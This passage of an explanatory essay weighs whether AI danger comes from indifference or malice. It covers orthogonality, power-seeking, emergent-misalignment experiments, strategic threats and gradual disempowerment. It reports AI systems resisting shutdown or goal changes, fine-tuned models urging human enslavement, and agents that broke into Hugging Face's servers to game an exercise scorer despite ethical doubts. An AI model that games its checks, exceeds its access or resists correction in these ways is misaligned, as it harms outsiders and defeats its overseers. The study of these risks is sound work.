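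Indifference is a less fitting description when a machine kills people to stop them from building a rival, because their deaths are a deliberate means to an end rather than a side effect. This still isn't malice in the sense used here, because killing them is not the goal. Similarly, a burglar who shoots a guard to reach a safe would have preferred that the guard not be there.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case at greater length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is their conclusion, and "it" means superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding.

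Such confidence in the conclusion requires confidence in every premise. Someone who gave each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about a 41% chance. MIRI answers that the specifics matter little because so many paths lead to the same outcome. In its view, not knowing which goal a superintelligence will have doesn't make the chance of survival 50%, just as not knowing the winning lottery numbers doesn't give a ticket a 50% chance of winning.

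### The variable that nobody mentioned

In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, Stuart Russell gave a general reason why leaving something out of an objective is dangerous. If a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

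Soares used the apprentice's broom to make a similar point in his 2017 talk, which MIRI published. In his example, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The score doesn't depend on whether the floor stays dry or the apprentice survives. The broom also has no reason to stop when the cauldron looks full, because it can't be quite certain that it is, and one more bucket makes a full cauldron slightly more likely.

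An AI can harm people simply because its objective leaves them out. Suppose 100 units of land are divided between an AI's project, which gets x units, and people, who get y. If the AI's objective is only to maximize x, it takes all 100 units and people get none. The objective doesn't call for y to be small, but y falls to zero because every unit people keep is one the project doesn't have.

This result depends on the competition for land. If the objective also omitted the colour of the AI's buildings, and every colour took the same resources, the AI would have no reason to choose an extreme shade. The result also depends on how much land the AI can use. An AI whose project could use only 30 units would have no direct reason to take the other 70, though it might still take them as insurance, for instance so that nobody could use them against it. So Russell was right to say "often" rather than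 "always".

An AI that cares about people a little might maximise ln x + 0.01 ln y, which gives y a weight of 0.01 against 1 for x. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 50 to 100. The AI does best when one more unit would add the same value on either side, which means that 1/x = 0.01/y and y is one hundredth of x. Of 100 units, people get about 0.99 and the project gets about 99.01.

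With the same weight but no logarithms, the AI maximises x + 0.01y. Every unit it moves from people to the project, including the last, adds 1 to this sum and subtracts 0.01, so people get nothing. The same holds for any weight below 1, so an AI that valued people's land at 99% of its own would still take all of it.

### Does intelligence bring good goals with it?

Bostrom is the best-known defender of the orthogonality thesis. He wrote that "intelligence and motivation are in a sense orthogonal," in a passage that MIRI quotes in its guide to further reading. He pictured them as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent.

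The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't imply that they are all equally likely, or that a dangerous one is likely at all. In a 2016 reply to Yudkowsky on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is automatically nice, humans included. He thought Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, which Caplan found plausible. The thesis therefore undercuts the hope that intelligence alone will make a machine good, but the rest of the case for danger depends on the claim about training.

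Moral realists hold that certain acts are wrong whatever anybody thinks of them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover that killing people is wrong, much as it might discover a law of physics. Some realists add that nobody can fully grasp that an act is wrong without acquiring a motive to avoid it. If both views are right, no machine could understand everything and still kill everyone.

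Bostrom anticipated this in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argued that a machine could have all of that and still lack whatever other ability it takes to grasp moral facts or be moved by them. A historian can predict what a medieval bishop would have condemned without sharing the bishop's faith. Similarly, a machine could know exactly what people call wrong and have no motive to avoid it.

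The realist can answer that moral philosophy is one of the cognitive tasks that matter, so a machine that couldn't do it well would not be smarter than human. But this shows only that a smarter-than-human machine would have moral knowledge. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether such knowledge motivates by itself, and it would be rash to stake human survival on one answer.

Even if true morality exists and motivates machines, it might not favour the people alive today. A perfectly impartial system might conclude that it should use the Earth to support a much larger number of happier beings.

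### Would training on human data produce concern for people?

MIRI's case that training won't produce concern for people rests partly on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains only by how well they spread genes, but people came to care about things that used to go along with spreading genes, such as sweet and fatty food, rather than about spreading genes itself. Once people could invent junk food, what they craved no longer reliably matched what helped spread their genes. *The Problem* predicts that training will likewise give AI goals that match the developers' wishes in familiar conditions but differ from them elsewhere. The essay adds that a system may answer an ethics test correctly without having human values.

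The best reply is that developers don't draw an AI's goals at random from all possible goals. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, first learn by predicting large amounts of human writing, much of which expresses concern for other people. So even if most conceivable goals would be fatal to humanity, the danger depends on which goals this kind of training tends to produce.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes (2026) writes an imaginary dialogue in which an optimist objects that almost none of the minds anyone has met, human or artificial, are ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes accepts this for current language models, which he thinks get nearly all their abilities by imitating people who are mostly not ruthless.

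But he sees another way for a machine to do impressive things, which he calls consequentialism. The machine has preferences about the future and searches for whatever actions will satisfy them. He argues that this search turns harmless aims into ruthless behavior. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make the human's happiness as probable as possible, and drugging the human by force would do that. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He cites programmers who built such systems before language models became dominant and found that the systems exploited any loophole in the objective.

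Byrnes then argues that superintelligence requires consequentialism. Humanity invented language, science and industry without an older civilisation to copy, and a superintelligence would have to go beyond its human examples in the same way. He thinks someone will modify language models so that they can do this or, if that isn't possible, companies will eventually turn to another design that can. Either way, he thinks, the protection from imitation disappears.

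That last step is the doubtful one. A reader replied under the essay that a system that started out imitating people might keep humanlike goals as it got better at pursuing them. Humans, for example, pursue goals with great ingenuity, and most aren't ruthless because, as Byrnes himself says, evolution gave them social instincts. He answers that if a system kept learning by itself for the equivalent of centuries, what it had taken from human writing would gradually fade. He may be right, but nobody has run a system long enough to find out. Companies already add a good deal of trial-and-error training after imitation, so current models combine the two sources of ability that he separates.

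The objection seriously weakens arguments that only count possible goals. It is less effective against the argument from evolution, which is about what a particular kind of training produces. It also leaves open how much concern an AI would acquire, and what kind.

### Would a little care be enough?

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, disagreed with Soares on this point. He doubted that a superintelligence would be completely indifferent to humans, though he did not dispute that a completely indifferent one would be deadly. Humans care a little about weaker creatures and what those creatures want, and he thought humans would collectively give up more than a millionth of their resources to respect those wants. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him to be about 90% confident that an AI would give up less than a trillionth. He found that confidence hard to justify, since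 humans are the only advanced minds we can examine and, by his estimate, would give up a million times as much.

He went through the likely explanations of human kindness, such as attachment to babies and the need to trade favours, and found no reason to think that AI training would lack equivalents. Developers train models to imitate people who are known to be kind, and reward them for appearing kind. He conceded that evolution shaped human feelings while humans were fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets cleverer, which might remove kindness wherever being kind meant giving something up. He still thought an AI takeover had roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and would be a terrible outcome either way.

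Soares replied that there are many ways to care about weaker creatures and that few of them would suit the creatures. An AI might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves, or it might change people into something it liked better. If humans met a young alien species, he guessed, they would try to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than simply give them what they wanted. Christiano answered that ordinary people try helping differently when they find that someone hates their help. By the end, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than before that an AI would keep people in some altered form instead of killing them.

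Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate took place, raised a different doubt. He expected kindness to change unpredictably as a mind grew more powerful and thought harder about it. An AI might come to feel that it owed kindness to some ideal human it could create, and that living humans had no special claim to it.

Yudkowsky argued that a smarter-than-human AI wouldn't spare the Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. In a 2024 essay, he compared asking an AI to leave us that light to asking a man with 170 billion dollars for 77 dollars, which is about the same fraction. The man's wealth doesn't make him hand over the money. This refutes the claim that smallness alone will save humanity. Christiano's argument is different because it includes a reason why the AI might want to spare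 us.

The land example shows that such a wish has to give people a share of what the AI has, or the AI's wealth won't help them. If people need half a unit to survive, the AI with logarithms and a weight of 0.01 leaves them enough, 0.99 units. If they need five units, they die unless the AI's weight on people rises above 0.05. Now suppose the AI has 100 billion units to divide instead of 100, which is roughly the difference between owning a planet and owning a great many stars. With logarithms, even a weight of one billionth leaves people 100 units, while without logarithms they still get nothing.

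Choosing a logarithm assumes part of the answer. Because ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero, any positive weight on it guarantees people something. Nobody knows whether a real system's values would take this form.

An AI might also care about people's survival but nothing beyond it. A reader's comment on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives an example in made-up units of value. The AI loses 1 unit for each person it kills, gains 1,000 from using a star for its own purposes, and gains 10 from letting people use the star instead. Such an AI would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but would never give those people a star. The reader thought there was only about a 1% chance that training would produce anything like this.

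Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, is a researcher at Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually command. He thinks it about 85% likely that an AI would be motivated enough to accept this, either because it cared slightly about people or because it expected some other powerful being to reward it for sparing them.

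Greenblatt also lists ways in which a small motivation to spare people could fail. The AI might be in such a hurry that a month's delay would matter a lot. Several AIs might be racing each other, so that none could slow down without falling behind. Or sparing people might be such a low priority that the AI never acted on it. People would also have to survive the takeover itself, during which killing many of them might be useful to the AI. He estimates that about half of humanity would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, and the figures are best read as one careful person's judgement.

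So a little care could be enough if the AI cared about the people who actually exist, valued their survival more than what it would have to give up to preserve them, and was not rushed. Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that all these conditions would hold. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to their book, warns against treating alignment as a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, and it might not leave people a respectable share of anything.

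The outcome Christiano and Greenblatt hope for is still bleak. Greenblatt notes that an AI barely motivated to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter. People would survive, but this would still be an existential catastrophe.

### Would most goals call for power?

Instrumental convergence is easy to see in simple cases. A machine whose goal is to cure a disease, prove a theorem or make paper clips will do better with more computers, and it can't pursue that goal after somebody switches it off. *The Problem* concludes that an AI needs no survival instinct to resist being shut down, only capability and a goal. The same goes for attempts to change its goal, because an AI with a new goal would stop working on the old one.

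Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. Their result resembles an agent's choice between two doors. One leads to a single closed room, which is like being switched off, and the other leads to a hall with ten rooms off it. If the agent's favourite room is equally likely to be any of the eleven, it will choose the hall ten times out of eleven, because the hall keeps more options open.

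The philosopher David Thorstad concludes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that theorems of this kind fall well short of supporting the fear of catastrophe. The example shows one gap, since choosing the hall is very different from taking it away from everyone else. An agent may have some reason to want more options without having enough reason to disempower humanity to get them.

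J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, asked in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. He found no general tendency towards the other means that Bostrom lists, such as gathering resources. Whether seizing a power station would serve the agent, for example, depends on what it wants and what else it could do, and random desires vary too much to make seizing it generally the better choice. Gallow concluded that these findings support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

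The natural reply to Gallow is that the desires won't be random. Companies want AI that can run a business or a research programme for months, and a system that does this well has to get money, computers and cooperation, and keep going when something blocks its way. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. This is a good reply, but anyone who points to what companies train for to show that AI will seek power can't then go back to random goals to show that it won't care about people. Companies also train for helpfulness and restraint. The effect of that training would have to be weighed against the pressure to seek power, and we can't do that with a theorem about goals in general.

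### Could people and machines simply coexist?

Even a power-seeking machine with no concern for people might leave them alone if it had more to lose than gain by fighting them. Many species coexist in this way. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. Humans could probably exterminate bees but have good reason to protect them. Humans and jellyfish occasionally harm each other but mostly keep apart. Those who find these examples reassuring add that greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier, as well as killing, so it doesn't necessarily make killing the better option.

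The examples are selective because a survey of the creatures people now live alongside leaves out the many extinct species that stood in humanity's way. Jellyfish have been lucky that people don't want to live where they do. The land example suggests that coexistence becomes fragile when both sides need the same thing and one side can take it.

David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage gives economists a more careful version of the hopeful case. A country that is better at producing everything still gains by trading with a weaker one, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. *The Problem* argues that the law fails once the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it. Horses worked for people for thousands of years, but after the car arrived, people sent many of the surplus horses to be made into glue rather than looking for other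 work that horses did relatively well.

The reply assumes that overpowering people would be easy. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal and never sleep. In a week they would do about two hundred years of thinking, though MIRI acknowledges that their experiments would still take time. AI Impacts considers less dramatic routes. Minds only slightly cleverer than people might be able to develop highly destructive technology, or AI systems might gradually gather wealth and influence, without a battle, because they were better at it.

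There may be a period when AIs are powerful enough to threaten people but could still lose a conflict with them, so that a deal makes sense for both sides. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposed making AIs very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and setting up institutions to support contracts that both people and AIs could trust.

Risk aversion would make the AI in the land example slower to fight. Suppose people offer it 50 of the 100 units for certain. If it tries to seize everything instead, it gets all 100 if it wins and is left with 1 if it loses. An AI that values each unit equally will fight once its chance of winning passes about 49%, while one that values land by its logarithm will wait until the chance reaches about 85%. Training for risk aversion could therefore keep the peace much longer, though not indefinitely if the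 AI kept getting stronger. Developers would first need a training method that reliably produced the aversion.

### What the conclusion depends on

A machine doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, written for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, treats consciousness as a serious question but a separate one from intelligence. The chess program Stockfish wins games whether or not it experiences anything. A dangerous machine also doesn't need emotions, and there doesn't need to be a moment when it turns against its makers, since it may have had the same goals all along and only recently become able to act on them.

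An AI system could also be dangerous without misunderstanding anybody. A system clever enough to be dangerous would probably know that its owners didn't want to die, as people sometimes object, but it would act on that knowledge only if it already had a goal that gave it a reason to. Developers would have to instil that goal while the system was still too weak to resist correction.

The conclusion does require a system that can keep steering events towards a result over a long time and in the face of opposition. A system that answered questions brilliantly but pursued no goals would not meet this requirement, though its users could still do great harm with it. The system's goals must also put it in competition with people for something they can't do without, as the project does in the land example. And the system must be strong enough to win, or become so before anyone corrects it. One such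 system could be enough if other AIs couldn't or wouldn't stop it, so the danger could remain even if most AIs were harmless.

Extinction isn't necessary either. Replying to critics of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, its author says that perpetual oppression would count as disempowerment just as extinction would. He adds that the choice between these meanings affects only the premise about instrumental convergence. Keeping people permanently out of power is easier for a machine than killing everyone, and many more goals would give it a reason to disempower people than to kill them all.

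## Harm that indifference does not explain

"Indifference rather than malice" can mean two things. The modest reading is that a smarter-than-human machine could be deadly without hating anyone, which is what the argument from indifference is meant to establish. The sweeping reading is that the danger from AI comes from indifference, so nobody needs to worry much about malice. Several kinds of harm don't seem to fit the sweeping reading, and one or two also cast some doubt on the modest one.

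### People who mean harm

A group that wants to start a pandemic is malicious, and a more capable AI system makes the group more dangerous whatever goals the system has.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, plans to avoid severe harm from AGI. They group risks partly by who has bad intent, if anyone does, because defending against a bad user takes different measures from defending against a bad machine. They name four areas:

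- Misuse. A user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use it to attack a country's infrastructure.
- Misalignment. The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent. It might give its overseers a confident answer that they can't fault but that it knows to be wrong.
- Mistakes. The system causes harm without realising it. An AI agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it didn't know that the line needed maintenance.
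- Structural risks. The harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and changing one person or one system would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues warn that these areas overlap and don't cover everything. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it escape from the company's computers, which would be both misuse and misalignment. The areas also leave out harm that the developer intends. If a government built an AI system to crush its opponents and the system did so, nobody would have acted against the developer's intent, so it would not be misuse by DeepMind's definition.

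Their paper deals mainly with misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe mistakes unlikely, and they think structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply. They also leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later work.

Indifference describes at most part of one area, misalignment. Even there it is an imprecise description, because Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly. They count harm as misalignment if its cause lies in the system or its training, and as a mistake if the cause lies in surroundings that the system wasn't told about, as when it makes a joke about death to someone at a funeral. By this test, a lending program that rejects applicants from minority groups is misaligned, although it hardly has goals. So is a system whose training has led it to sincerely believe that some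 harmful action is good. Like a fanatic, such a system may care a great deal about people and be wrong about what helps them.

AI could also remove some of the obstacles that hold malicious people back. Someone who wants to kill thousands of people usually needs expertise and helpers, and any helper may refuse or go to the police. Shah and colleagues point out that AI could supply the expertise and the workforce, help the attacker avoid detection, and change faster than laws and police forces adapt. They give the example of a person who can already use a car as a weapon and may in future be able to use a fleet.

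Curing indifference would not prevent misuse and might make it worse. An obedient system will obey murderers too, unless developers also teach it when to refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think an alignment method could in principle avoid adding to the risk of misuse, but that many current methods plausibly add to it.

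Human malice therefore refutes the sweeping reading. It doesn't affect the modest one, which is about machines that pursue goals of their own.

### A model that learned to write bad code

A malicious AI would be a more direct challenge. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported behaviour that looked very much like malice. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, meaning they trained it a little further on a specialised set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for help with computer code, each followed by an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples concerned politics, morality or the future of humanity.

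Betley and colleagues then asked the model about other things. On eight questions they had selected, it gave what they called misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and on a wider set about 6% of the time. It said that AI should enslave humans, admired Nazi leaders and gave users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never did this. They called the effect "emergent misalignment".

They also ran controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. The second control is more informative because the code had the same flaws, but the user had asked for them, for instance to teach a class on security. Bad code alone therefore didn't make the model hostile. The effect apparently depended on whether the assistant in the examples was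 helping the user or quietly harming them.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, the subtle ones slightly more so, while the correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

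Fine-tuning on wrong advice can make a model broadly misaligned even when it has no safety training to wear away. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It started out giving a few bad answers in narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but fine-tuning made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary version. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests that fine-tuning wears away the safety training companies add at the end, but this result shows that can't be the whole explanation.

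The measured rate at which a model turns hostile depends a good deal on how its answers are judged. In October 2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reported rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data, based on eight answers to each of 168 prompts on other subjects. Researchers usually have another AI model judge the answers. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored identical answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

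Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on material that was odd but harmless. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological themes. A rate of 5% may therefore mean only that unusual training has disrupted a model's normal behavior. Rates near 30% are much harder to dismiss, but they come from other models and a different scoring method, so 5 points can't simply be subtracted from them. Comparing good and bad data within one experiment gives better evidence than any single percentage, and both Betley's team and Wang's found a clear difference.

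### Learned characters

The leading explanation is that the model has taken on a character. To predict human writing, a language model has to learn how different sorts of people write, including swindlers, bullies and the villains of novels. Fine-tuning then trains it on answers in which an assistant quietly harms the person it is supposed to help. The quickest way to fit those answers may be to become more like a villain in general, which would also change the model's answers on subjects other than code.

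Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many "features", each of which tends to be active for a particular kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers and tested the effect of turning each one up or down. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment, and they named the strongest the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Because the researchers changed the feature's activity instead of only observing it, these results are evidence that the feature helps cause misalignment.

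They also used reinforcement learning to reward a different model for wrong answers, without showing it any examples of them. The model became misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and can't contain a description of a villain. This suggests that the character was already in the model and the reward only had to select it. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

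In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated where the character comes from. In four models with public parameters, they turned up single features and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been well behaved. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with those features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and the use of power to do harm.

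### Is it malice to play a villain?

An actor who plays Iago doesn't want to ruin anyone. Similarly, if a fine-tuned model is only playing a part, one could say that it imitates malice well without having any.

The comparison with an actor is flawed because an actor has a self apart from the role and would stop if the dagger turned out to be real, whereas nobody has shown that a language model has such a self. On the persona account, the polite assistant that most users meet is also a character that training has selected. Someone who dismisses the villain's hostility as performance should therefore be equally cautious about the assistant's kindness.

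An agent that was malicious, rather than one that only sounded malicious, would presumably look for another way to hurt people when its first attempt failed, and would give something up to do so. Most of the experiments don't test for this, because they score individual answers. Gupta and colleagues note that the same behaviour can come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a habit that training rewarded, or a real internal goal. The hostility is also easy to remove. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it in a model that had learned insecure code. A settled wish to hurt people should be harder to remove than that, though the model had no opportunity to resist the retraining.

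To villagers below a dam, it makes little difference whether the system that opens the gates hates them or is playing someone who does.

Emergent misalignment weakens a common reason for ignoring malice, that hatred of humans is only a tiny, peculiar part of the space of possible goals. It doesn't refute the more modest claim that a machine could be deadly without malice. Optimists point out that models learn concern for people from human writing, but models also learn malice from it, and training on a few thousand examples of bad car advice can make them act maliciously.

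### What the agents wanted in July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 damaged outsiders, so their motives are a better test than answers to a questionnaire. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

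OpenAI had given the agents security exercises with an automatic scorer, and some of the exercises turned out to be impossible. Many agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. It looked at 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. It judged that this was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and that about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR does not list a wish to harm Hugging Face or anyone else among the motives. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

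The agents took something from Hugging Face that they thought would be useful, but they behaved as though other people's interests counted for something, so indifference alone does not explain the attack. They often recognised that it was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Most of those with doubts went ahead anyway, and one explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Their concern for others, if that is the right word, was too weak to make much difference, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a little care will be enough.

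Some agents also spent effort on work that could only help other agents, and a few accepted that they would probably fail their own exercise so that the group could learn something. A machine that only maximises its own score would not do this, so the simplest picture of an indifferent AI doesn't quite fit their behaviour.

METR had AI tools sort the motives and did not have time to check the results in detail. An agent's writing may also give an incomplete account of its motives. Even so, the incident gives the modest claim some support, because the agents did serious harm with no apparent malice. It can't show how a smarter-than-human system would behave, because these agents were not smarter than humans.

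### Harm as a threat

A kidnapper with nothing against a hostage can still have a reason to make them suffer, because the threat of suffering gets the ransom paid. An AI that neither liked nor disliked people could have the same reason to harm them if somebody else cared about them.

Suppose one AI, the guardian, looks after people's interests, and another cares only about its own project. The project AI demands 20 units of the people's land. If the guardian refuses, the project AI threatens to do something to the people that the guardian considers as bad as losing 50 units. Let *p* be the guardian's estimate of the chance that the threat is genuine. Refusing has an expected loss of 50*p* units and giving in loses 20, so the guardian does better to give in once *p* is above 40%.

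Suppose the project AI would lose 5 units by carrying out the threat, and that it always does so if the guardian refuses. If *q* is the chance that the guardian gives in, the threat is worth making when 20*q* is greater than 5(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 20%. This calculation doesn't include what the people would suffer, so the project AI is indifferent in the strict sense. It still has a reason to threaten something terrible, because if it raises the harm from 50 to 500, the guardian should give in whenever *p* is above 4%.

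Even two very intelligent agents could reach the point where the project AI carries out its threat. Once the guardian has refused, the project AI would lose 5 units and gain nothing by punishing people, so its threat looks like a bluff. Both sides can see this in advance. The project AI may therefore bind itself to carry out its threats to make them credible, while the guardian may bind itself never to give in, to deter threats. If both do so before learning what the other has done, the project AI punishes people although neither agent wanted that.

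The Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit that studies how to prevent extreme suffering, has worked on this kind of conflict. One proposal, from the researcher Tobias Baumann, is to give the guardian a "surrogate goal". Its developers would make it care about something trivial, such as the existence of a particular useless object, as much as it cares about harm to people. The other side would then threaten the object instead of people, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. This works only if the other side believes that the guardian cares about the object, and if the surrogate goal doesn't make the guardian easier to exploit.

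The slogan's "rather than malice" is correct for strategic harm, because the agent that does the harm has no malice. But indifference normally suggests that people are safe when they have nothing a machine wants and aren't in its way. In strategic harm, they are in danger because another agent values them, and the machine gains from choosing what would hurt them most.

### A near miss

Brian Tomasik, an American writer on suffering, has argued that an AI whose values are close to human values may be worse than one whose values are further away, although most arguments about alignment assume that getting closer is an improvement. A completely indifferent AI would probably have little use for living minds, and once it had replaced them with machinery, there might be nobody left to suffer. An AI that had learned most of what people value might keep very large numbers of minds in existence but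 get one essential detail wrong. For instance, it might have learned that conscious life is precious but not that misery is bad.

In 2019, a small coding error at OpenAI caused a language model to learn to write what human raters liked least. Researchers were training the model to write text the raters liked, but the error reversed the sign of the reward. The model still wrote natural English, but because the raters had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low scores, it soon wrote only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

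This failure was possible only because the model had a detailed measure of what people dislike. Arbital advises keeping any AI one builds far from a design that would bring about something worse than extinction. On this view, an AI for a limited task shouldn't contain a full description of human values, so that no single error could make it pursue their opposite. A powerful system with such an error would fit the definition of malice, since harming people would be its final goal, even though nobody involved hated anyone.

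Few errors are exact reversals, and a system that is nearly right might also be nearly as good as one that is completely right. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the terrible cases are. Their importance also depends on how one compares suffering with extinction. Suppose some alignment research lowers the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, raising the chance of a good future by nine points and the chance of a future full of suffering by one. If extinction counts as zero, the research is worthwhile as long as the bad future is less than nine times as bad as the good one is good. Many people would accept that bet, but someone who gives much more weight to suffering than to happiness might refuse it.

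Near misses also limit the slogan, because they show that indifference isn't the worst thing that could go wrong and that reducing it doesn't always reduce the danger. They don't show that indifference is harmless.

### Disempowerment without a villain

The harms discussed so far all involve an agent, human or artificial, that chooses a harmful act. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a way humanity could lose control of its future without any such agent. David Krueger co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 research agenda on existential safety.

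"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present mainly because they can't run without people. People also steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Most people can afford to buy coffee because somebody needs their work. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even harsh rulers a reason to educate their subjects and keep them reasonably content. Harmful ideologies have limits too, because they die out if they destroy the communities that believe in them.

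AI that does nearly all of this work better and more cheaply would remove the dependence. This can happen without any company wanting it, because a firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, and employers stop paying to train them, so human skills decline before machines have fully taken over those jobs. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who contribute little. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since companies that gain from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

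Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable or even become rich, perhaps on a basic income, but have less and less say in the direction of the economy and culture. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Either could be permanent, which Kulveit and colleagues would count as an existential catastrophe.

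Getting every AI system to do what its owner intends would not prevent this, because the firm that replaces its staff is already getting what it asked for. DeepMind's scheme treats this as a structural risk, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control in much the same way, as unintentional harm that involves many agents and has no single defining event. The market itself could be called indifferent to human welfare, but the word would then no longer refer to the goals of an AI system, and correcting those goals would not remove the danger. If the mechanism is real, gradual disempowerment therefore counts against the sweeping reading of the slogan.

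The main objection to gradual scenarios is that people would notice they were losing power and stop it. People who lost their jobs would know it, and as voters they would still outnumber the owners of AI companies. They could tax the companies, share out the proceeds or forbid machines to hold certain offices. They would also have AI advisers, and an adviser that served its user's interests would warn them where things were heading. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. A frightened electorate might try to interrupt that progress.

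Kulveit and colleagues reply that people's means of resistance would weaken at the same time. People might use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies with growing economic power would also influence the state. AI could give governments far more control over what citizens believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. A country that held back on its own might also fall behind others.

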